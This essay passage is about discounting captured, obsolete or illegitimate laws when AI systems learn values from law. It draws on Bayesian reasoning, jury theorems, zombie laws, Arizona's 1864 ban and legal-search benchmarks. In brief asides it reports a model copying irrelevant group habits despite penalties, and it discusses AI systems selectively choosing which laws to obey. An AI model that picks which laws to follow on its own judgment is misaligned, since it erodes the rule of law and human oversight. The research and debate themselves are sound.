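# Methods for discounting captured, obsolete or illegitimate law when inferring values

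## Law as evidence of what people value

Statutes, regulations and court decisions can be evidence of what a society values, but some are much better evidence than others. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to kill or harm animals on a federal list, and it can delay construction of a dam or a housing development to protect them. An observer who knew nothing else about Americans could reasonably conclude that many of them think wild species are worth protecting even when this requires sacrifices. Traffic rules reveal less about values. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 without any change in Swedish morals. The rule that Americans drive on the right shows that they want to avoid head-on collisions, but not whether they see any merit in the right-hand side.

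Nay, in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, proposes that AI systems learn social values from democratic law, and uses both laws as examples. The proposal depends on the value evidence of a law, which is whatever its existence or content lets an observer learn about the values of a population. The target population is the people, at a stated date, whose values the observer wants to estimate. The date matters because Britons in 1839 and Britons today are different people with different views.

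The driving rule is little evidence of what people value, but it also misleads nobody. Laws that seem to reveal a value but do not are harder to handle. For these, an observer needs a discount weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of a law's apparent evidence about values to keep.

### Obeying a law and learning from it

A law can bind people without being good evidence of what they value. A self-driving car in Ohio must keep to the right, but its designers should infer almost nothing about Ohioans' values from that rule. A repealed statute, by contrast, binds nobody but may still be good evidence of what people valued when legislators passed it.

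Research on whether AI systems should obey the law treats law as a limit on conduct. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone) should be loyal to the people they serve only within the bounds of the law. Such an agent refuses to commit extortion because it is illegal, and needs no theory of why legislators banned it. The proposal leaves open which laws an agent must follow and how strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues do observe that obeying the law against murder matters far more than obeying the one against jaywalking, but they are ranking the laws by what is at stake, not by how well each serves as evidence of what people value.

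Learning values from law matters most where no legal rule applies and an AI system has to extrapolate. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, suggests that a system could study public spending and conclude that society values childhood education above adult education, and local sports teams above graffiti collectives. But if a team's owner won the subsidy by lobbying, the system would draw the same conclusion whether or not residents wanted to pay. The system should therefore give that subsidy less weight as evidence of what people value, though the taxes that fund it are still due.

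### Nay's proposal

John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, made an earlier version of the argument in *Law Informs Code* (2023). The paper starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values. Developers cannot specify in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation, so they train systems on a partial substitute and hope that the systems generalise well. Legislators and parties to contracts face the same difficulty, and legal systems have had centuries to work on it.

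Nay uses law in two ways. Private law, such as the law of contracts and of trustees, offers methods for interpreting one person's vague instructions. Public law provides a regularly updated record of what society does not want people, or their machines, to do to others, and only this record is relevant to inferring social values. Nay sets enforcement aside and treats law as data. Nay would also reserve lawmaking for humans, so that law continues to record human views.

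Nay, drawing on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, argues that statutes are evidence of what people value because legislators who misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats, and so have good reason to study it. A statute therefore works like a summary of the available polling, weighted by people with a stake in getting it right. For this reason, Nay ranks legislation first as a source and opinion polls second.

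The argument is good when voters notice a law, can punish the legislators behind it, and have recently had the chance to do so. A subsidy buried in a long bill fails the first condition, a law governing people who can't vote fails the second, and a Victorian statute fails the third.

Ethical theory is the other rival, and Nay gives six reasons for not making it the main framework:

- No ethical theory is unified and precise enough to build a system on.
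- Ethical theories lack rigorous tests and have little record of use outside universities.
- Philosophers have no settled precedent, even within a single theory.
- No mechanism exists for bringing the public to accept whichever theory developers might choose.
- No society-wide process would revise that theory as moral views changed.
- Companies want to avoid liability, so AI that learns from law is easier to sell than AI that maximises morality.

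Not all six reasons support treating law as evidence of what people value. Fear of liability would lead a company to make its systems obey the law even if the law recorded nobody's values. The point about public acceptance concerns legitimacy, meaning who has the right to decide. The point about revision does concern evidence, but it is the most open to objection of the six. Legislatures can revise law as opinion changes, but they often don't, and Boeglin, who shares much of Nay's outlook, grants that legal change can lag social change.

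Nay concedes that law reflects the historical distribution of political power and aggregates values imperfectly. Interest groups influence legislation, and political bias affects courts and agencies that are supposed to be independent. Nay mentions that newer statutes might give a more current picture of public attitudes, and that methods for making machine learning fairer, such as correcting the data before training or the predictions afterwards, might help researchers estimate how expressive legal data is. Nay offers no formula for weighting laws by their "expressive power", roughly how much they convey about people's attitudes, and treats this as an open research problem. Nay wants the solution to account for historical injustices that keep some areas of law from updating fast enough to express current views.

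### Three ways a law can mislead

A captured law serves a narrow group against the wider public's interest or wishes. The US Filled Milk Act of 1923 banned interstate shipments of skimmed milk enriched with vegetable oil. Dairy producers, who faced cheap competition from this product, had lobbied for the act, so it is weaker evidence of public anxiety about food purity than it first appears. Some of that anxiety was probably real, which is why a discount weight can take values between 0 and 1.

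An obsolete law remains in the code after the conditions or opinions behind it have gone. London's Metropolitan Police Act of 1839 made it an offence to beat a carpet in the street, and the provision was still on the statute book this century. It is fair evidence that Londoners of the 1830s disliked dust in crowded streets, but it is very weak evidence of the values of a target population that cleans its carpets with vacuum cleaners.

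A law is illegitimate when the body or procedure that produced it has no sound claim to speak for the people the law governs. South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 dictated where people could live according to their race, and the parliament that passed it answered to an overwhelmingly white electorate. The act is some evidence of what that electorate would support, but almost no evidence of what South Africans as a whole valued. The weight it deserves therefore depends on which population's values the observer wants to infer.

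The list deliberately omits injustice. A cruel law that most people wanted, and still want, is accurate evidence of cruel values, so a sound test should not discount it. Boeglin notes that some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex, and is concerned that AI systems could absorb those values. Discounting can help if such laws misrepresent what the population values, but if they are accurate, the objection is to learning values from that population at all, and changing the weight of the evidence does not address that.

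### Dworkin on legal mistakes

In the 1975 article "Hard Cases", the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a law can keep its force while losing its influence. He imagined a judge of superhuman learning and patience, named Hercules, who decides novel cases by working out which principles best justify the existing law as a whole. No set of principles will justify every statute and precedent, so Hercules has to treat some of them as mistakes.

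Dworkin distinguished two effects that a legal decision can have. Its specific authority settles the matter it addresses. Its gravitational force is its influence on other cases, which arises because fairness requires judges to treat like cases alike. A statute that Hercules classes as a mistake keeps its specific authority but loses its gravitational force. In Dworkin's example, Hercules still applies a statute that limits airlines' liability, but will not cite it as a reason to weaken other injured people's claims.

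Hercules may not call a law mistaken merely because it is inconvenient. One permitted ground is that the principle behind the law has lost its appeal and is unlikely to produce further decisions, which is close to obsolescence as defined above. Another is that the principle is unjust. This second ground suits a judge, who has to justify the use of state power, but not an observer who wants to know what people value. Dworkin's method also classes each law as either mistaken or not, whereas a discount weight can be partial.

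*Dworkin and Unjust Law* (Dyzenhaus 2022) discusses an objection that shows where the analogy is weak. In a legal system dedicated to extreme injustice, the best explanation of the law will be a repugnant ideology, and Hercules would seem to have a legal duty to extend that ideology to new cases. Dworkin came to reject the account of law's authority that led to this result. Anyone who estimates values from legal texts alone has a similar problem. Under apartheid, a test that discounted laws that fitted badly with the rest of the code would have discounted a statute that treated the races equally. So the tests need facts from outside the code, such as who could vote, who lobbied and what officials enforced.

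### The dispute over discounting

Boeglin considers the complaint that law is unrepresentative even in democracies and entrenches existing inequalities of power. Boeglin replies that the remedy is to reform the law for everyone, because its flaws do not explain why AI systems should follow different rules from the rest of us. This is persuasive as an argument about obedience but much less so as an argument against discounting, because an observer can doubt that the Filled Milk Act expressed public sentiment without claiming to be exempt from it. Reform is also slowest where discounting matters most, since the beneficiaries of a captured law will usually fight its repeal, and a system that infers values from that law in the meantime will learn the wrong ones.

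In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) hold that a well-aligned system would clearly refuse to comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are more cautious about other cases, and ask what a system should do about a lawful tax that harms most of the population, or one that falls on a minority too weak to change it. They warn that if AI systems pick which laws to follow, they could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and in time erode the rule of law.

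The warning concerns which laws a system follows, and a system can follow a law to the letter while learning little from it. Kolt and colleagues give a reason for discounting when they note that AI systems might magnify the biases in existing law. Still, discounting a law as evidence can weaken a system's obedience to it. Statutes are often ambiguous, and a system that discounts a statute as captured may read it narrowly wherever the wording allows. Hercules avoids this by applying the airline limit in full within its own terms. An AI system could do something similar if it settled what a law requires without consulting the weights it gives laws as evidence, perhaps by predicting how a court would rule, an approach that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss along with its practical limits. It would then use the weights only for questions that the law leaves open.

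Other critics, in online discussion of Nay's proposal, deny that law is a privileged source of values. One described it as a partial expression of values, inconsistent between jurisdictions and not always humane, and saw no reason to rank it above other non-fiction, or even novels and poetry. This critic argued that a capable AI system could make its own synthesis from all of these and from direct observation. The objection does apply to inferring values, since it weakens every law as evidence, including sound ones. But it doesn't support taking laws at face value. If law is one source among many, an observer has even more need to know how far to trust each piece of it. Nay replied that no other process would win the public acceptance that a shared set of values needs. That may well be right, but it defends law's legitimacy without showing that law accurately reflects what people value.

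The same critic argued that a very capable system will understand what humans want anyway, and that the danger is that it won't care. If so, better estimates of human values will not make such a system safe, although the argument does not make the estimates any less accurate.

Discounting has its own legitimacy problem, which none of these replies removes, because somebody has to choose the tests and set the weights. A developer that discounted every law it disliked as captured would be presenting its own ethics as the public's, and Nay's complaint about companies that "dictate their ethics by fiat" would fully apply to it. Publishing the tests in advance and applying them to popular and unpopular laws alike would at least let outsiders catch a developer doing this.

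## Estimating how much a law reveals

Anyone who publishes tests for discounting laws must first state whose values the tests estimate, at what date, and in what sense of "value". The tests could estimate what a majority prefers now, the majority's considered judgment (what people would think after hearing the evidence and arguments), or what people should value, whatever they currently think.

The same law can deserve different weights depending on what it is used to infer. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder, although polls found that most Britons wanted to keep it. The act deserves a weight close to 0 as evidence of what the majority preferred. It is better evidence of considered judgment, because MPs had argued over hanging for years and voted without party instructions, though they were not representative of Britons. Its weight as evidence of what Britons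 should value depends on whether careful deliberation tends to find moral truth, which facts about 1965 cannot settle.

Elections have the same ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* asks whether voters choosing a president are judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Nobody can say whether the voters were right without first picking one of these questions. The examples below use majority preference, which is the safest default for work on legal data because surveys can check it.

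A law's date needs equal care. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled populations whose values drift slowly and sometimes jump, while each person's AI assistant repeatedly updates an estimate of that person's values. If the assistant gives new information a 10% weight at each step, about a third of its estimate after ten steps still comes from the starting point. The assistants also influence their users, so an outdated estimate pulls people back towards values they were leaving, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. Their model contains no laws, but a legal code is also a slowly updated estimate of people's values, and an AI system that ignored the dates of statutes could cause the same problem.

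### Law as a signal of attitudes

McAdams, on whom Nay relies, uses an attitudinal theory of law to explain part of why people often comply with laws that officials barely enforce. Most people want others' approval but have only a rough idea of what others approve of. Elected legislators have good reason to find out. When they ban smoking in restaurants, a smoker learns that more people object to smoke than the smoker had thought, and stops smoking there to avoid their disapproval. An observer estimating values can make the same inference about what people object to and ignore the question of compliance.

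Rasmusen (2015) reviewed McAdams's book on the subject in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* and added the qualification that a new law is evidence about whichever group was powerful enough to pass it. That group may be a majority, or a minority with strong feelings that got its way by lobbying or trading votes. In Rasmusen's example, the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage showed that opinion had changed among the legal elite, but it was only indirect evidence about Americans in general.

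Rasmusen goes further and argues that if people think government announcements are purely interest-group politics, "laws will have no information content." This is right only if public opinion has no effect on which laws pass. Usually it has some effect, and the practical problem is to estimate how much.

A law can also show that many people break its rule, which McAdams calls violations signalling. Legislators seldom raise the penalty for something that nobody does. When six Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Perhaps the fine showed parents how common lateness was, or perhaps they felt less ashamed of being late once they could pay for it. If the first explanation is right, a statute against some conduct is evidence that a majority disapproves of it and that a sizeable minority does not disapprove enough to stop.

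### The jury theorem

*The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* (Dharmapala and McAdams, 2003) argues that citizens can learn from legislators' votes even if legislators are no better judges than anyone else, because a legislature can know more than any of its members. The theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, concerns a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows, and approaches 1.

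If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in the 435-member US House of Representatives about 98% of the time. Dharmapala and McAdams illustrate this with a public smoking ban. Each legislator has a little private information about the issue, and the vote pools it, so citizens who see the ban pass can reasonably revise their beliefs even if no single legislator knows more than they do.

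In that model, legislators have private information about the issue itself, such as how harmful second-hand smoke is. The model needs a small change to apply to public attitudes. The correct answer becomes "most of the public favours a ban", and the private information becomes what legislators learn from letters, local meetings and conversations with constituents.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, consider the classical Condorcet jury theorem inapplicable as it stands because voters are not independent. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's but does not remove shared causes. If every legislator hears from the same well-organised restaurant owners, they will tend to make the same mistake. Under more realistic assumptions, larger groups still do better, but even a very large group can be no more reliable than the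 evidence its members share.

The requirement that *p* exceed one half can also be interpreted in more than one way. Edelman argues in *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that the theorem's meaning in law depends on which model of probability underlies the phrase "more likely than not to vote correctly". A legislator might read public opinion correctly on 60% of all bills but misread it on most dairy bills, because dairy farmers write more letters than milk drinkers do. For those bills, the theorem implies that adding legislators makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member of the House is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

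Dharmapala and McAdams first model sincere voting, then consider strategic voting, legislators who want to be seen taking a position, and lobbying. Strategic voting can produce a result that no voter believes is right. Suppose a juror on a panel of nine believes the defendant is guilty. The juror's vote matters only if the other eight split evenly, and in that case four competent people believe in innocence, so the juror votes to acquit. If everyone reasons this way, the panel acquits a defendant whom all nine think guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that this happens often. The reasoning is unstable because it assumes that everyone else votes sincerely, and in a large group a single vote so rarely decides the result that even a mild wish to be honest will outweigh the strategic motive.

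Party discipline is probably a bigger problem in legislatures. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* proves robust versions of the theorem, but these versions require people to vote on their own judgment instead of with a faction. If 435 members follow two party leaders, their votes contain roughly as much information as two people's judgments.

When a legislator votes for a smoking ban to please constituents, the vote provides no new evidence about smoke, but it is good evidence of what the legislator thinks constituents want. Such position-taking helps us infer public attitudes, provided that the legislator is trying to please the whole public and not only donors. Lobbying can weaken both kinds of evidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much.

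### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the law = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the law would pass if most people supported it, divided by the probability that it would pass if they did not. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the law suggests public support.

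In this example, which uses invented figures, an observer has no idea whether most people support a ban on some product and so starts at even odds, or 50%. The legislature would pass the ban with probability 0.8 if most people supported it and 0.3 if they did not. If the ban passes, the observer multiplies the odds that most people support it by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, which gives about 2.67 to 1, or a probability of about 73%.

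If lobbyists then join both sides, with better-funded ones in favour of the ban, legislators pay less attention to the public and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.6. The ratio falls to 1.17. The same ban now moves the observer's belief only to about 54%, because it is almost as likely to pass if the public does not want it as if the public does.

A law's passage is evidence of popular support only if the law was more likely to pass with that support than without it. If the probability was 0.95 with the support and 0.9 without it, the law's passage is almost no evidence that the support existed. People who defend a law as an expression of public values often show that it had plenty of popular support but don't consider how likely it was to pass without it.

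The ratio also gives the discount weight a precise meaning. One convention, borrowed from statistics, is to raise the ratio to the power of the weight. A weight of 1 keeps the ratio at 2.67, and a weight of 0 turns it into 1, which leaves the observer's belief unchanged. In the example, lobbying has the same effect as a weight of about 0.16.

No weight between 0 and 1 can move a ratio from above 1 to below it, so discounting never turns evidence that people wanted a law into evidence that they opposed it. This is right, because learning that dairy producers lobbied for the Filled Milk Act removes a reason to think that Americans wanted the ban without suggesting that they opposed it. The act would be evidence of opposition only if Congress had been more likely to pass it when most people disliked it.

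Such laws are possible. Rasmusen quotes the writer Theodore Dalrymple, who concluded that communist propaganda aimed to humiliate people and so worked better the less it matched reality. A regime with that aim might impose a loyalty oath precisely because people hated taking it. But an observer would need direct evidence of such a motive before treating a law as a sign that people hold the opposite values, and evidence of lobbying is not enough.

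### Noise and bias

Noise and bias can both make a law a poor guide to public opinion. Noise pushes in either direction by accident, as when a popular bill dies because the session runs out of time or an unpopular one passes because its opponents miss the vote. These accidents tend to average out as an observer collects more laws, but bias doesn't, because it pushes in the same direction every time.

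Suppose a researcher uses each farming law to estimate the percentage of people who support farm subsidies. Noise throws a typical estimate off by 10 points, and all the estimates are 8 points too high because farmers lobby better than taxpayers. Averaging 100 laws with independent noise cuts the noise to about 1 point but leaves the 8-point bias, so the researcher becomes much more confident in a wrong answer. Adding laws from other jurisdictions helps only if those laws do not share the bias.

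Counting votes within one legislature has the same weakness. Under Condorcet's assumptions, if each legislator is right with probability *p*, each vote in the winning margin multiplies the odds by *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 1.22 when *p* is 55%. Starting from even odds that the public supports a bill, a 55 to 45 vote would raise them to about 7 to 1, and a 75 to 25 vote to about 23,000 to 1. The second figure is not credible, because legislators share parties, donors and newspapers, so a large part of the margin is the same evidence counted many times.

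An observer can reduce noise by collecting more data. To deal with bias, the observer has to find out what is pushing the laws in one direction, and then either discount the laws it affects or look for a source it does not affect.

### When there is no law

The absence of a law can be evidence too. In the first version of the worked example, the ban fails with probability 0.2 if most people support it and 0.7 if they do not. If it fails, the probability that most people support it drops from 50% to about 22%. In the version with lobbyists, it drops only to about 43%.

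These figures assume that the legislature considered a ban, but usually there was never a bill. The absence of a law is strong evidence that most people don't disapprove of something only if their disapproval would probably have led to a law. For example, most people think it is wrong to betray a friend's secret, but few of them want the police involved. Suppose that a law against it would pass with probability 0.02 if most people disapproved and 0.01 if they did not. If the law passed, the odds that most people disapproved would double, but if it did not, those odds would fall by only about 1%.

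The absence of a law may reveal little about what people value, partly because informal norms can do the same job. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) describes norms as substitutes for law. In Shasta County, California, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that ranchers and farmers settled disputes over straying cattle through gossip, negotiation and occasional reprisals, and paid little attention to who was legally liable. An observer with only the county's legal code would have missed most of the rules its residents lived by. A constitution may also forbid a law that most people want, or legislators may leave people free to choose because the public values that freedom. A bill that was voted down is therefore much better evidence of public values than the absence of a law.

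### Coordination rules and silly rules

The rule about which side of the road to drive on has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 for any claim about which side people prefer. Other coordination rules are harder to interpret because some people care about their content. Rasmusen's example is the US standard for "organic" lettuce. The standard's existence is evidence that shoppers want a label they can trust, but its exact definition is weaker evidence of what they think "organic" should mean, because each producer wants the standard to match its existing practices and the best-connected producer may have gotten its way. A law's existence and its content can therefore need separate weights.

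*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) draws a related distinction between important and silly rules. A rule is important if one person's compliance directly gives someone else a material benefit, as obeying a speed limit does, and silly if nobody else gains materially, as with many dress codes. Among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, men make arrows using only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the arrows warm. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine hunting trips, and the men used nine of them. But the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village.

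Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to explain why groups might keep such rules. Agents in groups of 100 met in pairs and saw whether a bystander would punish a rule-breaker. They left if they came to believe that too few members would punish violations of important rules, and silly rules gave them more chances to find out. The researchers then made the agents unsure how many members were punishers. When 60% were, staying was worthwhile, and about three quarters of the groups survived if nine in ten interactions fell under silly rules that burdened agents only slightly. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. Leaving was the better choice when only 40% were punishers, and groups with many silly rules then broke up faster. If agents already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*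 (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

People may enforce a rule vigorously partly to show that rules in general still hold, so vigorous enforcement does not prove that they care about what the rule requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes an AI system could make if it missed this. It might expect dress codes to be as similar across societies as rules against dangerous driving, although silly rules can vary for any reason or none. It might also compromise equally on all rules when it could not follow every one, instead of protecting the important ones.

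Still, being "silly" is not enough reason to discount a rule. The definition covers only material benefits, and people value many things that bring none. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that such rules can mean a great deal to those who follow them. A law requiring shops to close on a holy day may be excellent evidence of religious values even if it makes nobody richer or safer. A better test is whether legislators would have been less likely to pass the rule if people had not held the value. The holy day law probably passes this test, while a law setting which side of the road to drive on does not.

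Current AI systems may not draw these distinctions unaided. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a language model among others that would share their reasoning only if its messages followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". When the other models also displayed habits unrelated to the rule, the newcomer copied them, even when the researchers penalised it for doing so. In one case it concluded that four different markers were compulsory when the group enforced only one symbol. Paying attention to which messages the others refused reduced the copying but did not end it. The experiment used invented norms in a small debating group, whereas statutes set out their rules openly. Still, the text of a statute does not show which requirements people care about, and a model that cannot tell a rule from a habit is unlikely to work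 that out from the text.

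## Finding void law and weighting the rest by age

The text of a statute does not show whether it is still law. Legal codes contain provisions that courts refuse to enforce, that later statutes have displaced, or that expired decades ago. Anyone inferring values from a code should therefore first find out which parts still have legal effect, and then decide how far to discount each remaining law for its age.

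### Why a court cannot delete a statute

*Zombie Laws* (Wasserman 2022) points out that courts "strike down" laws only figuratively. An American court that finds a statute unconstitutional orders particular officials to stop enforcing it against the people who sued, but the statute stays in the code until the legislature repeals it. Officials who disagree with the court can still threaten to enforce it against other people, although the attempt will fail once it reaches a judge who follows the precedent. Federal appeals judge Gregg Costa named such provisions zombie laws. If a higher court later abandons the precedent, a void law still on the books can come back into force without a new vote.

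A statute can also be void even if no court has ruled on it. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) the US Supreme Court considered only a Texas law against gay sex, but its reasoning made similar laws in other states unenforceable. A search for judgments that name a particular statute will miss these laws.

Many of them are still in print. About a decade after *Lawrence*, Governing's *12 States Still Have Unconstitutional Anti Sodomy Laws* reported that only two of 14 states had repealed their sodomy laws. A 2023 count, summarised in the National Criminal Justice Association's *Sodomy Laws Still on Books in 12 States Draw Advocate Concerns*, also came to 12. The states on the list were different, because Alabama and Utah repealed their laws in 2019 and the later count probably included states whose own courts had struck theirs down before 2003. Void marriage provisions are more common. In 2022 the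 news service Stateline counted 35 states with a same-sex marriage ban in their constitution, statutes or both. Voters in California, Colorado and Hawaii have since removed marriage provisions from their constitutions.

### Arizona's 1864 abortion ban

A later statute can displace an earlier one without mentioning it, which lawyers call implied repeal. Courts are reluctant to find an implied repeal because they presume that legislators who want to repeal a law will say so. They usually do so only if the two laws cannot operate together or the later law plainly replaces the whole earlier scheme.

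Arizona shows how hard the result can be to predict. In 1864 its territorial legislature outlawed abortion except to save the woman's life, and set a prison sentence of two to five years for helping someone get one. The main objection to the law's pedigree is in the title of Balls & Strikes' *Arizona Supreme Court Revives Abortion Ban Passed Decades Before Women Could Vote*. A court blocked the ban in 1973, after the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, but the legislature never repealed it. In March 2022 legislators passed a second law, which barred doctors from performing most abortions after fifteen weeks. Three months later the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the state asked its courts to lift the 1973 injunction.

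The courts then had to decide whether the modern statutes had displaced the ban. According to Justia's summary of *Planned Parenthood v. Mayes*, an appeals court held that prosecutors could not use the ban against doctors who complied with the modern rules. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed in April 2024. It held that the fifteen-week law created no right to an abortion and so neither repealed nor restricted the ban, and that with *Roe* overturned, nothing else prevented enforcement. The fifteen-week law, passed in 2022, also contained a clause denying that it repealed the ban.

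Legislators voted to repeal the ban within a month. That November, 61.6% of voters approved Proposition 139, which added a right to abortion to the state constitution, and a judge then permanently blocked the fifteen-week law, as Washington Examiner's *Arizona's 15-week abortion ban blocked following voter referendum* reported. In February 2026 another judge ordered the state to stop enforcing several older restrictions, including a ban on abortions sought because of a non-fatal genetic abnormality, according to Associated Press' *Judge strikes down old Arizona abortion restrictions that clash with voter-backed guarantees* (2026). These restrictions will stay in the code as void law unless legislators repeal them.

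Checking whether a law is valid is necessary, but it does not show whether people still support it. In April 2024, someone who checked only validity would have counted a near-total abortion ban among Arizona's current laws, seven months before a large majority voted for a constitutional right to abortion.

### What the survival of a void law shows

People who dislike a law have reason to object when officials enforce it. Some will complain, candidates will promise repeal, and legislators who leave the law alone may have to answer for it at the next election. Its survival therefore suggests that later electorates tolerated it at least somewhat. A void law lacks this part of ordinary law's democratic pedigree, because nobody goes to prison under it and legislators gain little by spending time on its repeal. Prosecutors could not use Arizona's abortion ban between 1973 and 2022, so the legislature's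 failure to repeal it in those years is almost no evidence of what Arizonans thought of it.

Legislators sometimes keep a void law on purpose. Wasserman notes that they may think the court was wrong and hope the precedent will change, or may even pass a new law they know is unenforceable to provoke a test case. Governing reported that Louisiana's legislators sided with religious and conservative groups and refused to repeal the state's sodomy law. That vote is better evidence of their attitudes than silence would have been, but weaker evidence than a vote on an enforceable law, because most of the consequences were hypothetical. Gay rights groups did say, however, that the police were still using the law to target gay men. The clause in Arizona's 2022 act deserves similar caution, since *Roe* was still in force when legislators voted for it.

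A ruling that a law is void does not weaken the evidence from the original vote. In 2006 Congress renewed expiring parts of the Voting Rights Act by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. In 2013 the Supreme Court voided the formula that determined which states needed federal approval to change their election rules. The formula is still on the books, and the votes are still equally good evidence of opinion in 2006. From the date a law became void, an observer should therefore stop counting its survival as evidence of people's values, but should not automatically set the law's discount weight to 0.

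### Checking whether a ruling still stands

Lawyers check old decisions with citators, databases that track how later courts have treated each case. Editors at services such as Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite read new decisions and flag any earlier decisions that those overrule, criticise or decline to follow. Citators also flag statutes that courts have held invalid. A statute may revive if a court overrules the decision that voided it, as happened to *Roe*, so an observer needs both kinds of flag.

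Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite often disagree. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, examined 357 citations that at least one of the three had marked as negative, and LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reports that all three agreed on only 53. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. The sample left out citations that no service had flagged, so the rate of disagreement over all citations must be lower.

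Language models have not yet been shown to be a safe replacement. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested models on 239 of Hellyer's citations, showing them the paragraphs in which one court discussed another's decision. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at sorting the citations into five broad categories, with 79% accuracy. But most of the citations merely limited or distinguished the earlier case, and the model recognised only 21 of the 30 that concerned an invalidated decision.

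Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, set a harder task by giving models the full text of Supreme Court opinions, often more than 17,000 words long, and asking which earlier decisions each one overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer for 73% of the 236 examples. GPT-5 scored 82% on rulings since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882, though there were just 17 of these older rulings. Models also named cases that the opinion only cited, or found one overruled case but missed another. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The weakness on old opinions matters here because much of the law an observer needs to check is old.

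### Surveying a whole code

Someone who uses a citator already has a particular law in mind. To check an entire code, an observer must first list the relevant provisions, and even governments have struggled to do this for their own laws. In 1982 the US Justice Department set out to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000.

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) presents the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), software built at Stanford's RegLab for such surveys. It splits a legal code into passages of roughly 1,000 words and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references needed to understand each one. A keyword filter then selects several thousand candidates, and a language model checks each against the researcher's criteria.

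In a search for federal crimes, STARA found 99.8% of the provisions on the most thorough existing list, plus 514 others. The researchers checked 50 of its results at random, and 49 were correct. It was less reliable on details, giving the offence, its severity and its penalty completely and correctly in 76% of another sample. General research agents from Google and OpenAI found 14% and 4% of the listed crimes, and a survey tool from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7%.

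Surveys of all fifty states have proved harder. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, collected the states' codes and tested models on unemployment insurance law. Systems that retrieve passages and pass them to a language model reached an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 would mean no missed provisions and no false alarms. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, later put 1,647 yes-or-no questions to three other tools. STARA answered 83% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64% and Westlaw AI 58%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

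The answer key came from Labor Department lawyers, and 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms were real provisions that the lawyers had missed. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers checked only some of the commercial tools' answers, so the 92% and 58% figures are not directly comparable.

Many of STARA's remaining false alarms came from expired provisions. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as a method that Michigan uses. The question had not specified whether expired rules counted, so a clearer question might prevent this mistake. Void law is harder to catch because STARA searches codes, not court rulings. A search of Arizona's code in 2023 could have returned both the 1864 ban and the fifteen-week law without showing which one doctors had to obey. An observer would have to check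 the results against case law, and none of these tests measured the error rate of searching and checking combined.

San Francisco used STARA to list every report that its code required, and city departments then said which ones were obsolete, duplicative or unnecessary. According to Stanford Law School's *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*, the city attorney proposed to delete or merge 174 of the reporting requirements, 36% of those the city could amend. Mission Local (2026) reports that the Board of Supervisors passed the resulting 362-page ordinance in July 2026 by seven votes to four.

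Some of the changes only removed dead text, such as one-time reports and duties tied to departments that no longer exist, according to San Francisco Public Press. But the ordinance also reduced audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted no, called the removal of reports a policy decision. An observer labelling laws obsolete faces the same difficulty, because they can check whether a department still exists, but judging whether an audit is worth its cost depends on the values they are trying to estimate.

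### Weighting by age

Once an observer has set aside void and expired provisions, age offers a simple way to discount the rest. In exponential decay, a quantity loses the same fraction of what remains in each period, and its half-life is the time it takes to fall by half:
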